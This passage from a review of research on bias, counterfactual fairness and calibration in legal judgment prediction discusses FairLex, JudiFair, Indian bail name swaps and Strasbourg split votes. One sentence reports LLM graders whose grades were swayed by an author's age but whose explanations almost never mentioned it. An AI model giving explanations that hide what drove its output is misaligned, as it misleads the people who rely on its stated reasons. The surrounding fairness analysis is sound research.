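In the US task, the model only identifies the subject of a written opinion, so it does not predict a judgment. In the other three data sets, the largest gaps are between respondent states and between areas of law. The gap between men and women is 6.2 points in the Strasbourg data and almost zero in the Chinese data, although women were the defendants in only 8% of the Chinese training cases.

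A shortage of training cases is a poor general explanation for the gaps. The group with the fewest cases had the worst score in only four of the ten comparisons. At Strasbourg, the model was trained on far more cases brought by men but did better on those brought by women. This was true both in cases against Central and Eastern European states and in cases against other states, so the mix of states does not explain the difference.

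Chalkidis and colleagues then tried five training methods meant to reduce such gaps. One trains the model on equal numbers of cases from each group. Group DRO also gives more weight to the group on which the model is currently doing worst. V-REx penalises differences between the groups' losses, and invariant risk minimisation searches for patterns that hold in every group. Adversarial removal suppresses information about the group, much as Santosh and colleagues suppressed distracting cues. The last column below gives the highest worst-group score among the five methods.

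| Comparison | Average, standard training | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg: respondent state | 53.2 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Strasbourg: sex | 57.5 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| Strasbourg: age | 54.1 | 46.2 | 49.8 |
| US: type of respondent | 75.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| US: direction of the decision | 78.1 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| Switzerland: language | 67.8 | 65.0 | 69.9 |
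| Switzerland: area of law | 69.4 | 56.9 | 56.0 |
| Switzerland: region | 69.7 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| China: sex | 60.2 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| China: region | 59.3 | 56.4 | 55.9 |

The last column overstates how well the methods work, because it shows the best method for each comparison, chosen after the test. No single method improved the worst group in more than four of the ten comparisons. Group DRO worked well for Swiss languages, but for Swiss areas of law it reduced the gaps mainly by making the model worse, which measuring the gaps alone would not reveal. The average fell from 69.4 to 57.5, and even the worst area lost four points.

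*FairLex* gives two inconsistent sets of results for respondent states. The group scores give a gap of 21.5 points, while the average and worst-group scores imply a gap of 16.6 points. The gap is large either way, but its exact size is uncertain.

Large language models show a similar gap. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on the Strasbourg test cases. Macro-F1 differed between the two groups of states by about 13 points for GPT-4.1, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 21 for o4-mini. These models were not trained on the benchmark's mix of cases, so that mix cannot be the only cause of such gaps. The difference between men and women was below five points for every model.

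Three small Llama models had the smallest gaps between states, at five points or less, and *HALF* rates them the fairest of the eight on this task. But their average scores were only 12 to 25. Mekky and colleagues suggest that greater legal ability may make models more sensitive to demographic attributes. A simpler explanation is that models that do badly on almost every case can't do much worse for one group.

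### Prison terms in China and bail in India

In *Equality before the Law*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used prediction models to compare criminal sentencing across seven regions of China. They trained a separate model on each region's cases to predict the prison term, then used all seven models, or "virtual judges", to predict the term for the same test cases. If courts in every region sentence alike, the predictions should be close together.

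For each case, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' predictions and divided it by the spread of actual sentences. They then averaged the results over all cases. They did the same with two models, one trained on male defendants and one on female defendants. As a check, they split cases from a single region into seven random groups and trained a model on each. Any disagreement between these seven models must come from chance and the models' own errors, because all their training cases came from the same region.

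| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups in one region | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

For traffic offences and for picking quarrels, a broad public-order crime, the regional models disagreed more than four times as much as the random ones. For fraud, most of the disagreement would have occurred even without any regional difference.

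Wang and colleagues conclude that inconsistency between the sexes is much smaller than between regions. Part of the difference in their table comes from comparing two groups with seven, because the standard deviation of two equally noisy predictions is, on average, about a third lower than that of seven. The conclusion probably still holds, because the figures for men and women are at least 40% lower than those for regions for every crime tested. The random check also used seven groups, so it does not show how much of the disagreement between the male and female models is noise.

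The study also tested ways to reduce disagreement between the regional models. When the models shared a text-reading component trained on all regions, disagreement over theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056, and the average error fell from 6.7 months to 5.2. A model for practical use could therefore become both more consistent and more accurate. An adversarial version, designed to remove regional information, also reduced disagreement but raised the error to 7.4 months. This increase is expected if actual sentences depend on the region.

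*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) examined religious bias in bail predictions. The researchers trained a decision tree on 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from Uttar Pradesh, using five keywords and two crime categories per case. They replaced Hindu names with Muslim ones and vice versa, and measured the change in the predicted probability that the court would refuse bail. The average change was 0.237. It was 0.48 for theft and 0.38 for dowry cases, but 0.071 for murder and 0.054 for drugs.

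The direction of the bias varied: switching to a Hindu name more often turned a predicted refusal into a grant in murder cases, but a grant into a refusal in dowry cases. These results come from a few cases and a very simple model, in which a name could be one of only seven inputs. Girhepuje and colleagues did not compare error rates, so the study cannot show whether the model was wrong more often about Muslims or Hindus. They also warn that the results are not evidence of bias in the courts.

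*IBPS* (2025) provides better data for such a comparison. Its 150,430 Indian High Court bail judgments are annotated with details such as age, health and criminal history, so researchers could compare errors among defendants with similar records.

### Biased labels

All comparisons of errors on past judgments treat the court's decision as the correct answer. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are correct only relative to how judges interpreted the law. If the judges were biased, a model can copy the bias exactly and still count as fair.

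Suppose two groups of 100 defendants submit the same set of bail applications, 60 strong and 40 weak. The court releases all 60 strong applicants in group A but only 40 of the 60 in group B. One model predicts every decision correctly, and another predicts release for everyone with a strong application.

| | Model that copies the court | Model that treats both groups alike |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 100% | 100% |
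| Accuracy, group B | 100% | 80% |
| Precision of "release", group A | 100% | 100% |
| Precision of "release", group B | 100% | 67% |
| False-positive rate, group A | 0% | 0% |
| False-positive rate, group B | 0% | 33% |

The model that copies the discrimination passes all three tests, while the even-handed model fails them all. The copying model would fail a test of demographic parity, because it predicts release for 60 people from one group and 40 from the other. But in real data, where applications are not identical, the same difference could arise because one group had weaker cases.

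COMPAS has a milder version of this problem. It predicts whether defendants will reoffend, not what a judge will decide, but records of reoffending also depend on whom the police arrest.

### Small groups and harder cases

Small groups make the estimates unreliable. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a legal version of BERT to assign Convention articles to Strasbourg cases. They grouped the 1,000 test cases by whether the text contained certain words about gender or ethnicity. Only 69 cases had no gender word, and 136 had an ethnicity word. The "gender" comparison is between texts that mention gender and the few that do not, so it provides little evidence about error rates for men and women.

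The rate at which the model assigned an article differed between cases with and without gender words by 14.9 percentage points on average, and between cases with and without ethnicity words by 11.9. The gap in false-positive or true-positive rates, whichever was larger for each article, averaged 21.6 points for gender words and 18.5 for ethnicity words. These averages cover seven articles with enough positive cases in the whole test set, but the smaller group may still have very few. Article 2, the right to life, applies to 56 of the 1,000 cases. If these are evenly spread, about four are among the 69 cases without gender words, and one more missed case would raise that group's miss rate by 25 points.

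The researchers also tried to reduce the gaps by changing how the model represents words linked to stereotypes, but this produced no consistent improvement over five training runs. Repeating the training mattered because the method seemed to raise the model's macro-F1 by about 1.3 points in one run, but lowered it by 1.4 on average. El Kacemi and colleagues report that an earlier study of Strasbourg cases by Brandl and others, which grouped cases by respondent state, also found no reliable benefit from such methods.

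A gap may also arise because one group's cases are harder to predict. In the Strasbourg part of *FairLex*, 57% of the test cases against the lower-scoring group of states had the outcome that the model predicted worst, compared with 7% of those against Central and Eastern European states. Much of the gap could therefore come from the mix of outcomes, without the model treating similar cases differently. An applicant suing France would still get a less reliable prediction, but giving the states equal weight in training might not help.

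### Using models to look for bias in courts

A model that absorbs bias from judgments is risky to use for advice, but it may be useful for studying the courts that issued them. Wang and colleagues argue that the best way to measure regional inconsistency would be to have judges from every region decide the same cases independently. Since that is unrealistic at scale, they use models as virtual judges. All the models predict the same cases, so differences between their predictions can't be explained by some regions having more serious crimes to judge.

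The method does not remove every difference between the regions' training cases. Suppose thieves in one region repay their victims more often, and the courts there reduce sentences for it but don't always mention the repayment in the facts. The region's virtual judge would learn to predict shorter terms for theft in general, and would seem lenient even if the region's courts followed the same rules as courts elsewhere. Researchers can use the method to find where the models disagree, but they would still need to read the cases to find out why.

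*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an asylum study that used prediction in a similar way. Its models relied more on institutional data than on legal factors such as the applicant's credibility. The researchers then examined six judges, three who granted asylum often and three who rarely or never did, and found that vulnerable groups had disproportionately gone to the strict judges. Choosing judges from the extremes makes outcomes unusually easy to predict from the judge alone, so the result may not hold for more typical judges. Comparing error rates could have missed that vulnerable groups were more likely to get strict judges, because a model can be very accurate for applicants whose judge refuses almost everyone.

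## Experiments that change one detail of a case

Male and female defendants often face different charges and have different criminal records, so a gap in a model's error rates between them can have many causes. A counterfactual test rules out most of these causes. Researchers change one detail of a case, such as the defendant's sex, and give the model both versions. The rest of the text is identical, so only the edit, or random variation in the model's answers, can explain a different prediction. The swap of Hindu and Muslim names in Indian bail cases was a test of this kind.

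The test also doesn't require knowing the correct judgment, so it can expose a model that copies a court's discrimination, which comparisons of error rates can miss.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) states the requirement formally, following a 2017 definition by Kusner and others:

Pr(Ŷ_a = o | Z = z, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′ = o | Z = z, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, Z is the rest of the observed case, and Ŷ_a is the prediction the model would make if the attribute were a. For a man with a given case, the probability of each predicted outcome o must be the same as if he had been a woman.

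However, changing a single detail can make a case implausible. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) points out that flipping one attribute leaves everything that depends on it unchanged, so a defendant might become a woman but still have served time in a men's prison. The study also had an LLM rewrite whatever the change would affect. This makes the text more realistic, but researchers can no longer tell which edits changed the prediction.

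### JudiFair

The largest test of this kind on court cases is JudiFair, which Hu, Xue and colleagues built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments for *LLMs on Trial* (2025). They used it to test 16 LLMs released between January 2024 and January 2025.

The experiment uses 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence. Of these, 25 concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's religion or the time of day. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The attributes have 161 possible values in total, and combining each value with each of 1,100 judgments gives 177,100 texts. Each text states one value outright, for example "Defendant is female." If the rest of the case contradicts this, the prompt tells the model to believe the added statement. The model plays a judge and gives a sentence in months without explanation.

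Hu and colleagues used three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments for which the model's answer changes when an attribute changes:

inconsistency = Σ (w_l × p_l) / Σ w_l

where p_l is that share for attribute l and w_l is the number of usable judgments for it.

Bias means that the changes lean in one direction. For each attribute, the researchers fitted this regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + Σ α_j × Treated_j + Σ β_i × ID_i + ε

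Treated_j is 1 if the text states value j, such as "female", and 0 if it states the reference value, "male". The ID terms give each judgment its own baseline, so the regression compares versions of the same case. Because the regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, α_j is roughly the proportional change in the sentence. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, α was 0.108 for female defendants, which would raise a sentence of 60 months to about 67.

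Imbalanced inaccuracy means the model's errors are larger for one value of a detail than for another. To measure this, the researchers replaced the outcome variable in the regression with the gap, in months, between the predicted and real sentences. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months and a model predicts 100 for a man and 200 for a woman. The model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced, because it is wrong by 50 months both times.

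The table shows seven of the 15 models tested at temperature 0. An effect counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time.

| Model | Inconsistency | Significant effects | Average error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 10.2% | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 62 |
| GLM 4 Flash | 7.5% | 26 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1% | 22 | 46 |
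| Mistral Small 3 | 18.6% | 19 | 70 |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 12 | 111 |

Hu and colleagues report an average inconsistency of over 15%. The figures for the 15 models average 20.6%, but two very inconsistent models raise this mean, and the median is 17.3%. Some of the inconsistency is unrelated to the attributes, because an LLM can answer identical queries differently even at temperature 0. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often that happened.

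The researchers found significant bias in 14 of the 15 models and significant imbalanced inaccuracy in 14. On average, the predicted sentences were wrong by about 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the predictions must often have been far too long. When a prediction is too long, any attribute that lengthens it also increases its error, so the measure of imbalanced inaccuracy partly repeats the measure of bias.

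### Checking for false alarms

Each attribute has one reference value, so 161 values leave 96 comparisons per model. With a threshold of 0.1, a model that ignored all the attributes would still produce about 9.6 significant effects by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely such a model would be to produce at least k of them:

P(k or more) = Σ from l = k to 96 of C(96, l) × 0.1^l × 0.9^(96 − l)

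This probability is 0.25 for LFM 40B, which has 12 effects, so chance could easily explain its result. The probability rounds to zero for the other 14 models.

If anything, the counts are too low, because they appear to be counts of attributes rather than values. For GLM 4, the summary gives 27, while the detailed results list 36 significant values.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the 96 tests are independent. They all use the same judgments, and many share their wording. The phrase "has no savings" describes the defendant in one test and the victim, defence lawyer, prosecutor or judge in others, so a single reaction to that phrase could produce up to five significant results. If the tests were independent, the number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 2.9. If every pair of tests had a correlation of just 0.05, it would be about 7. Nobody knows the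 true correlation, but at 0.05, 11 of the 15 models would still be more than two standard deviations above 9.6. The finding that most models respond to these sentences is therefore fairly safe, but the exact probabilities are unreliable.

A model's answer can change with one detail of a case even if the model isn't prejudiced. Three models gave sentences 1.5% to 2.7% shorter when the crime took place at 3 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. Prejudice seems an unlikely explanation, and it is more likely that almost any change of wording moves the answer a little. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds irrelevant sentences to multiple-choice legal questions and finds that the same change sometimes affects different OpenAI models in opposite directions. Effects of 2% in JudiFair, such as some of those for the victim's religion, need to be compared with the effects of harmless rewording before anyone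 can call them bias.

Most of the significant effects change the sentence by 1% to 15%. The largest effect is an odd one, in which LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings.

Hu and colleagues report a significant effect of the defendant's sex for nine models, six of which gave women longer sentences. These results do not support their claim that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts, for which they give more lenient sentences for women as an example. The same six models gave ethnic-minority defendants shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants. Since the six models come from different companies, this shared pattern may have a common cause, perhaps in how the researchers built the texts for sex and ethnicity.

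### Are more accurate models more biased?

Across the 15 models, those with smaller sentencing errors tended to have more significant effects (a correlation of −0.70). Hu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which a model that learns the patterns in real judgments becomes more accurate but also picks up their bias.

The evidence for this is weak, though it is possible in principle, since a model that perfectly predicts a biased court has to reproduce the bias. LFM 40B has by far the largest error and fewest effects. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which chance could explain (p ≈ 0.14).

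The number of significant effects also depends on how consistent a model's answers are. If they are erratic, the regression can miss even a large bias. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the number for Phi 4 fell from 39 to 12. Making answers more random does not make a model fairer, and they accept that randomness may hide bias. Comparing the average size of the effects would test the trade-off better than counting them.

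They found no link between a model's fairness and its release date, but the models were all released within about a year. Most were small or mid-sized, and nearly all answered without extended reasoning. The reasoning model in the table, DeepSeek R1 32B, was among the most accurate and the most erratic. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) examines reasoning directly, partly by switching the race in otherwise identical descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data. According to its subtitle, reasoning resolves some biases but creates more.

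### Parents in a Czech divorce

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tests models many times on one divorce case, whereas JudiFair uses many cases and tests each version once. In the divorce case, a couple in Brno have two school-age children, and both parents work full-time. The parents are called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The last paragraph gives one parent one of nine problems, including depression, heroin use, secret debts, violence towards the children and moving them to Prague without the other parent's consent. The model has to apply Czech law and state what percentage of the time the children should spend with each parent.

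Each of four models answered 720 times, 20 times for each combination of version, parent and problem. Of the 2,880 answers, 2,494 were usable. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 31.7% | 34.5% | +14.7 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 31.8% | +5.0 points |
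| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 27.3% | 30.2% | +4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% | −0.1 points |

The difference between Adam and Eve combines the effect of sex with that of their circumstances, because Eve also took the parental leave, is three years younger and earns slightly less. Parent1 and Parent2 have the same histories without the names, so the last column shows Eve's lead over Adam minus Parent2's lead over Parent1. For Llama 3.3 no difference remains, so its apparent preference for Eve comes from her circumstances. This comparison may still miss part of the effect of sex, since a model could infer from the parental leave that Parent2 is the mother.

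Claude Haiku 4.5's large effect comes mostly from a few problems, and some of those figures look wrong. For a parent who beats the other parent, the model gave Adam 27%, Parent1 29%, Parent2 30% and Eve 68%. For a parent who hurts the children, it gave Eve 67% and the other three 8% or less. The model might really favour mothers that strongly, or the program may sometimes have recorded the wrong parent's share, since 68% is close to what the other parent would get if Eve received 30%. This is hard to check because Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the models' full answers. If the suspect figures for the two kinds of violence and for controlling behaviour are reversed, the effect falls to about five points, similar to that of GPT-5 nano and Gemini.

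The researchers call their results preliminary and did not test for statistical significance. Twenty answers about one family are also weak evidence about other families. Adam always comes first, and no version gives him the parental leave and Eve the higher salary. Swapping only the names would have been a simpler test.

The prompt is a question about how much time the children *should* spend with each parent, not about what a court would order. Czech law is neutral between mothers and fathers, but in 2024 mothers received sole custody in 64.5% of cases, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model that favoured Eve might therefore predict court orders more accurately but give worse legal advice.

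### Other tests on newer models

Few of the counterfactual studies from 2026 test models on predicting real judgments. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) pairs Korean judgments with copies that differ only in attributes such as sex, nationality or region. The model labels a statement about the judgment as true or false, so the benchmark tests for bias in reading a decision rather than in predicting one.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had 20 recent LLMs play 12 different jurors in 500 invented cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Each case produced 960 answers, and on average the most common charge made up 64.5% of them. The answers were unanimous in only three cases. The cases were meant to be uncertain, however, and the 64.5% average combines differences between models, jurors and versions of the case, so it does not show how much any one detail mattered.

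*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested LLMs on grading texts rather than on court cases. Each text had a label describing its author. Labels for sex had no systematic effect on the grades, and those for ethnicity had small effects in mixed directions. Age had a strong effect, but the models almost never mentioned it when explaining their grades. Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for changing a detail and comparing the results.

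### Removing sentences from Swiss appeals

Removing text can also show whether a model uses the parts of a case that lawyers consider important. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction*, tried this with BERT models trained on the Swiss appeals. Two law students and a lawyer spent five months marking which passages in the facts of 108 cases supported the court's decision and which opposed it, and treated the rest as neutral. There were 36 cases in each of the three languages, and half of the appeals had succeeded.

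The annotators read the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, because the same fact can count for or against an appeal depending on how the court interprets it. This helped them agree, but it gave them information the models did not have. Santosh and colleagues measured agreement only for the German cases, before the annotators settled their differences. For each pair of annotators, the text marked by both made up 64% to 82% of the text marked by either. The annotators agreed least on passages that opposed the decision.

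The researchers then removed one to four sentences at a time from 74 test cases, which produced about 28,000 shortened texts. For each, they calculated:

score = confidence with the full text − confidence with the sentences removed

A positive score means the removed sentences supported the model's prediction, and a negative score means they opposed it. The table shows the F1, multiplied by 100, for how well these labels matched the passages the lawyers had marked as supporting the decision. The first row is a calculated baseline, the F1 expected from labelling each removal by coin toss.

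| Model | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 16.5 | 43.8 | 4.1 |
| One model per language | 15.1 | 40.2 | 11.2 |
| One model for all languages | 27.0 | 48.5 | 18.8 |
| The same, with translated training cases added | 22.0 | 45.7 | 19.7 |

The French scores look best only because supporting passages made up a much larger share of the French removals. Separate models for German and French did no better than the coin. Training on all three languages together helped, most of all in German. Adding translated cases made predictions more accurate in every language but worsened the match with the lawyers in German and French. A model with a higher macro-F1 therefore does not necessarily rely on better reasons.

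No model scored above 4 for passages that opposed the decision, but this result is harder to interpret because such passages were very rare. The scoring method is also harsh. It seems to count a removal as neutral only if the model's confidence does not change at all, although the lawyers considered nearly nine in ten of the German removals neutral. It also compares the reasons for the court's decision with the reasons for the model's prediction, so when the model predicts the wrong outcome, a sentence it uses correctly can count as a mistake.

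### Changing the name of the lower court

In the same study, Santosh and colleagues replaced the name of the lower court with the names of other courts, producing 1,127 altered texts. The name takes up about seven words out of 350. Changing it moved the models' confidence by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points. Depending on the model and language, it turned a predicted success into a dismissal in 0.1% to 4.9% of cases, and a dismissal into a success in 0.1% to 4.8%.

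These effects are small for the average appellant, but a court's name should not decide any appeal. The effects were often larger in models trained on all languages, especially in Italian, where those models also predicted better than separate models for each language. This resembles the trade-off that Hu and colleagues propose, but the pattern did not hold for every model or language.

Some of the effect may be legitimate, because a court's name can indicate the kind of dispute. If a model has learned that a court handles social insurance, replacing that court's name with a criminal court's would make the text contradictory, and the resulting change in confidence would not show favouritism towards a court.

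### Deciding which details should matter

Every counterfactual test depends on a legal judgment about which details are irrelevant. Hu and colleagues left out cases where the law makes an attribute relevant. For example, they did not vary a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because the offence depends on holding public office. They also excluded defendants under 18, whom Chinese law treats differently.

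Other attributes are harder to classify. Eleven models in JudiFair gave significantly longer sentences when a high court heard the case instead of a primary court, and none gave significantly shorter ones. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model predicting a sentence from an incomplete description could reasonably use the level of the court as a clue. A model acting as a judge with all the facts should ignore it, because the level of the court is no reason to punish someone more. Researchers studying the Strasbourg court disagree in a similar way about whether a model should be given the respondent state.

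Eight of the nine models that showed a significant effect of savings gave shorter sentences to a defendant with no savings than to one with a million yuan. In a fraud case, a model might treat the million as a sign of hidden profits or of a failure to repay the victim. Either could matter legally, but the added detail establishes neither.

A model can also pass these tests by ignoring the case. A program that predicts dismissal for every Swiss appeal never changes its answer when the lower court changes. Researchers therefore also need pairs in which the answer *should* change. *PROSE* (2026) describes how an LLM can make them by rewriting a case that supports a guilty verdict so that one element of the offence is missing and the rest stays as close to the original as possible. For example, a man who takes a stranger's suitcase might, in the new version, believe that it is his own. If he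 took several suitcases, the mistake has to cover every one, or he would still be guilty of theft.

*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests for this kind of sensitivity with 8,000 altered criminal cases and uses GPT-5.2 as one of its baselines. The altered cases average 135 Chinese characters, compared with 889 for the real cases in the same study, so the decisive fact is probably much easier to notice than in a court file. The pairs in *PROSE* are also simplified. Its instructions rule out self-defence, necessity, mental disorder and age as reasons for innocence, so a model could do well on the pairs and still convict someone who acted in self-defence.

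## Cases on which judges disagree

The altered cases in those tests have one right answer because the researchers wrote them that way. A real case can lack a clear answer either because facts are missing or because the law supports two answers. Suppose a prisoner complains to the Strasbourg court that his cell was too small, but the file does not give its size. Lawyers may predict different outcomes, but they would probably agree once someone measured the cell. Now suppose the prison stopped his letters to a journalist, nobody disputes the facts, and the judges differ on whether the security risk justified stopping them. No further fact would settle that disagreement.

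Machine learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge could remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. Benchmarks don't separate the two, because they label each case with the court's decision, which on a divided bench is the majority's. Predicting the minority's answer in a 4–3 case therefore counts as the same error as getting a 7–0 case wrong. Removing cases with mixed outcomes, as the Swiss researchers did, does not remove cases on which the judges disagreed.

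### Split votes at Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many judges voted each way on each article. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, extracted these votes for about 11,000 cases. They paired each case with each article the applicant had invoked, and about 7% of the 17,604 pairs had a split vote.

In about 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers, only one judge dissented. A lone dissent may not mean that the law was unclear, because earlier studies found that the judge from the respondent state dissents more often than colleagues when the court finds a violation.

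To see which cases divide judges most, Xu and colleagues used the entropy of the vote:

entropy = − (sum over both outcomes of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of judges who voted for an outcome. The entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for 6–1, 0.60 for 5–2 and 0.68 for 4–3.

| Feature of the case | Average entropy without it | Average entropy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent state with a "high reputation" (outside Central and Eastern Europe) | 0.48 | 0.51 |
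| Vulnerable applicant (Article 3 cases only) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Heard by the 17-judge Grand Chamber | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Listed by the court as a "key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The researchers must have left out unanimous votes, which would have pulled these averages close to zero. The table therefore shows how deeply judges split when they disagree, not how likely they are to disagree. The difference between states is statistically clear but tiny. The difference for vulnerable applicants is larger but less certain than the printed p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the test statistic implies a value of about 0.06. Xu and colleagues expected key cases to be more divisive but found them slightly less so. They suggest that the court prefers to give key-case status to judgments on which its judges agreed.

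They then trained a legal version of BERT to predict violations from the facts and the list of articles invoked. With rejected claims as the only negative examples, its F1 score was 69.3 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because the test set has only 112 split pairs, spread over ten articles. If an article has two violations among its split pairs, finding both instead of one can raise the average score by more than three points. The gap was larger, between 22 and 29 points, with ordinary BERT and on a separate set of validation cases.

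Legal difficulty may not be the whole explanation. F1 tends to be higher where violations are common, and the two groups may have different shares of violations. The facts also come from finished judgments, and when judges disagree, their account of the facts may be less one-sided and contain fewer hints about the result.

The researchers also measured how much the facts helped the model, by comparing the probability it gave the correct answer with the probability given by a model that saw no facts. The facts helped on unanimous pairs but made the correct answer slightly less probable, on average, on split pairs. Among the split pairs, this measure of difficulty was barely correlated with the degree of disagreement (−0.07, which chance could easily explain). With so few split pairs, most of them probably involving a single dissent, the test could have missed a modest relationship.

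### Calibration to outcomes and to votes

A model can be unsure in a useful way or a useless one, and there are two ways to check. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into M groups by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ from m = 1 to M of (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in group m and N is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 predictions and 80 are right, that group has a gap of 0.10.

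The other measure compares the model's probabilities with the judges' votes in a single case:

distance = ½ × (sum over both outcomes of |share of judges − model's probability|)

When judges vote 4–3 for a violation, the shares voting for and against are 0.57 and 0.43. A model that is 95% sure of a violation assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Each differs from the corresponding share by 0.38, so the distance is 0.38. If the judges had voted unanimously for a violation, the distance for the same prediction would be 0.05.

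A model that perfectly predicts how people disagree can still score worse on calibration than an ordinary classifier. Baan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a language task in which 100 people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They imagined a model that gives the exact share of people who chose each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, worse than the ordinary classifier's 0.14. Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not measure calibration against the majority's answer when people disagree.

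Whether a forecast should match the split in the judges' votes depends on who is using it. An applicant wants to know the chance of winning, which differs from the expected share of votes. If seven judges voted independently, each with a six-in-seven chance of finding a violation, a majority would find one about 99% of the time. With a four-in-seven chance each, a majority would do so about 65% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real judges deliberate together, but a well-calibrated forecast of the outcome should usually be more confident than the expected vote share. How closely a forecast matches the vote split matters more to someone who wants to know whether the law is settled.

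### Temperature scaling and training on votes

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to improve their model's confidence. One of them, temperature scaling, leaves the trained model unchanged and divides its raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. For two outcomes, this divides the logarithm of the odds by T. Using the validation cases, the researchers set T to about 5.5, which turns a confidence of 95% into 63%. The F1 score stays the same because temperature scaling never changes which outcome the model favours.

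The alternative was to train on vote shares. When judges found a violation by 4–3, the training target was 57% "violation" and 43% "no violation", rather than the 100% "violation" used in ordinary training.

The table gives the results for the legal BERT model, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| | Original model | Temperature scaling | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all pairs | 23.8 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
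| Distance from votes, unanimous pairs | 25.1 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| Distance from votes, split pairs | 41.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |
| Distance from votes, all pairs | 26.2 | 36.6 | 25.8 |
| F1, split pairs | 53.7 | 53.7 | 46.2 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the ECE because the model had been far too confident overall, and one number can correct that. But the same number applies to every case, so scaling doesn't help the model distinguish unanimous cases from divided ones. If its confidence was 95% in both a 7–0 case and a 4–3 case, it is now 63% in both, which is closer to the divided vote but further from the unanimous one.

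On split pairs, a program that answered "50%" every time would score roughly 24 to 30, if six in ten of the pairs were 6–1 votes and the rest were closer. The scaled model improved on the original but, at 28.3, did no better than such a program. The scaled model would still be more useful to an applicant than the original, because its stated chances of winning are about right on average.

Training on vote shares made little difference, probably because it changed few of the training examples. Only 960 of 14,513 training pairs had split votes, and a 6–1 vote lowers the target only from 100% to 86%. On the validation cases, the method reduced the distance on split pairs from 40.9 to 35.4, but this gain almost disappeared on the later test cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that some questions that once divided the judges had been settled by then.

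### Lawyers who mark different facts

Disagreement can begin before anyone reaches a conclusion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to read the facts of 40 Strasbourg cases, predict the outcome for each article invoked, and mark the words that supported their prediction. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

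kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across 76 pairs of cases and articles, the average kappa was 0.24 and the highest was 0.56.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from missing information. The lawyers said they needed to know whether a complaint was the applicant's main one and which part of Article 6 (the right to a fair trial) it concerned. Agreement averaged 0.15 for Article 6 and 0.26 for other articles. It was only 0.09 for the complaints, often secondary, that the court's database had omitted and the researchers had restored by hand.

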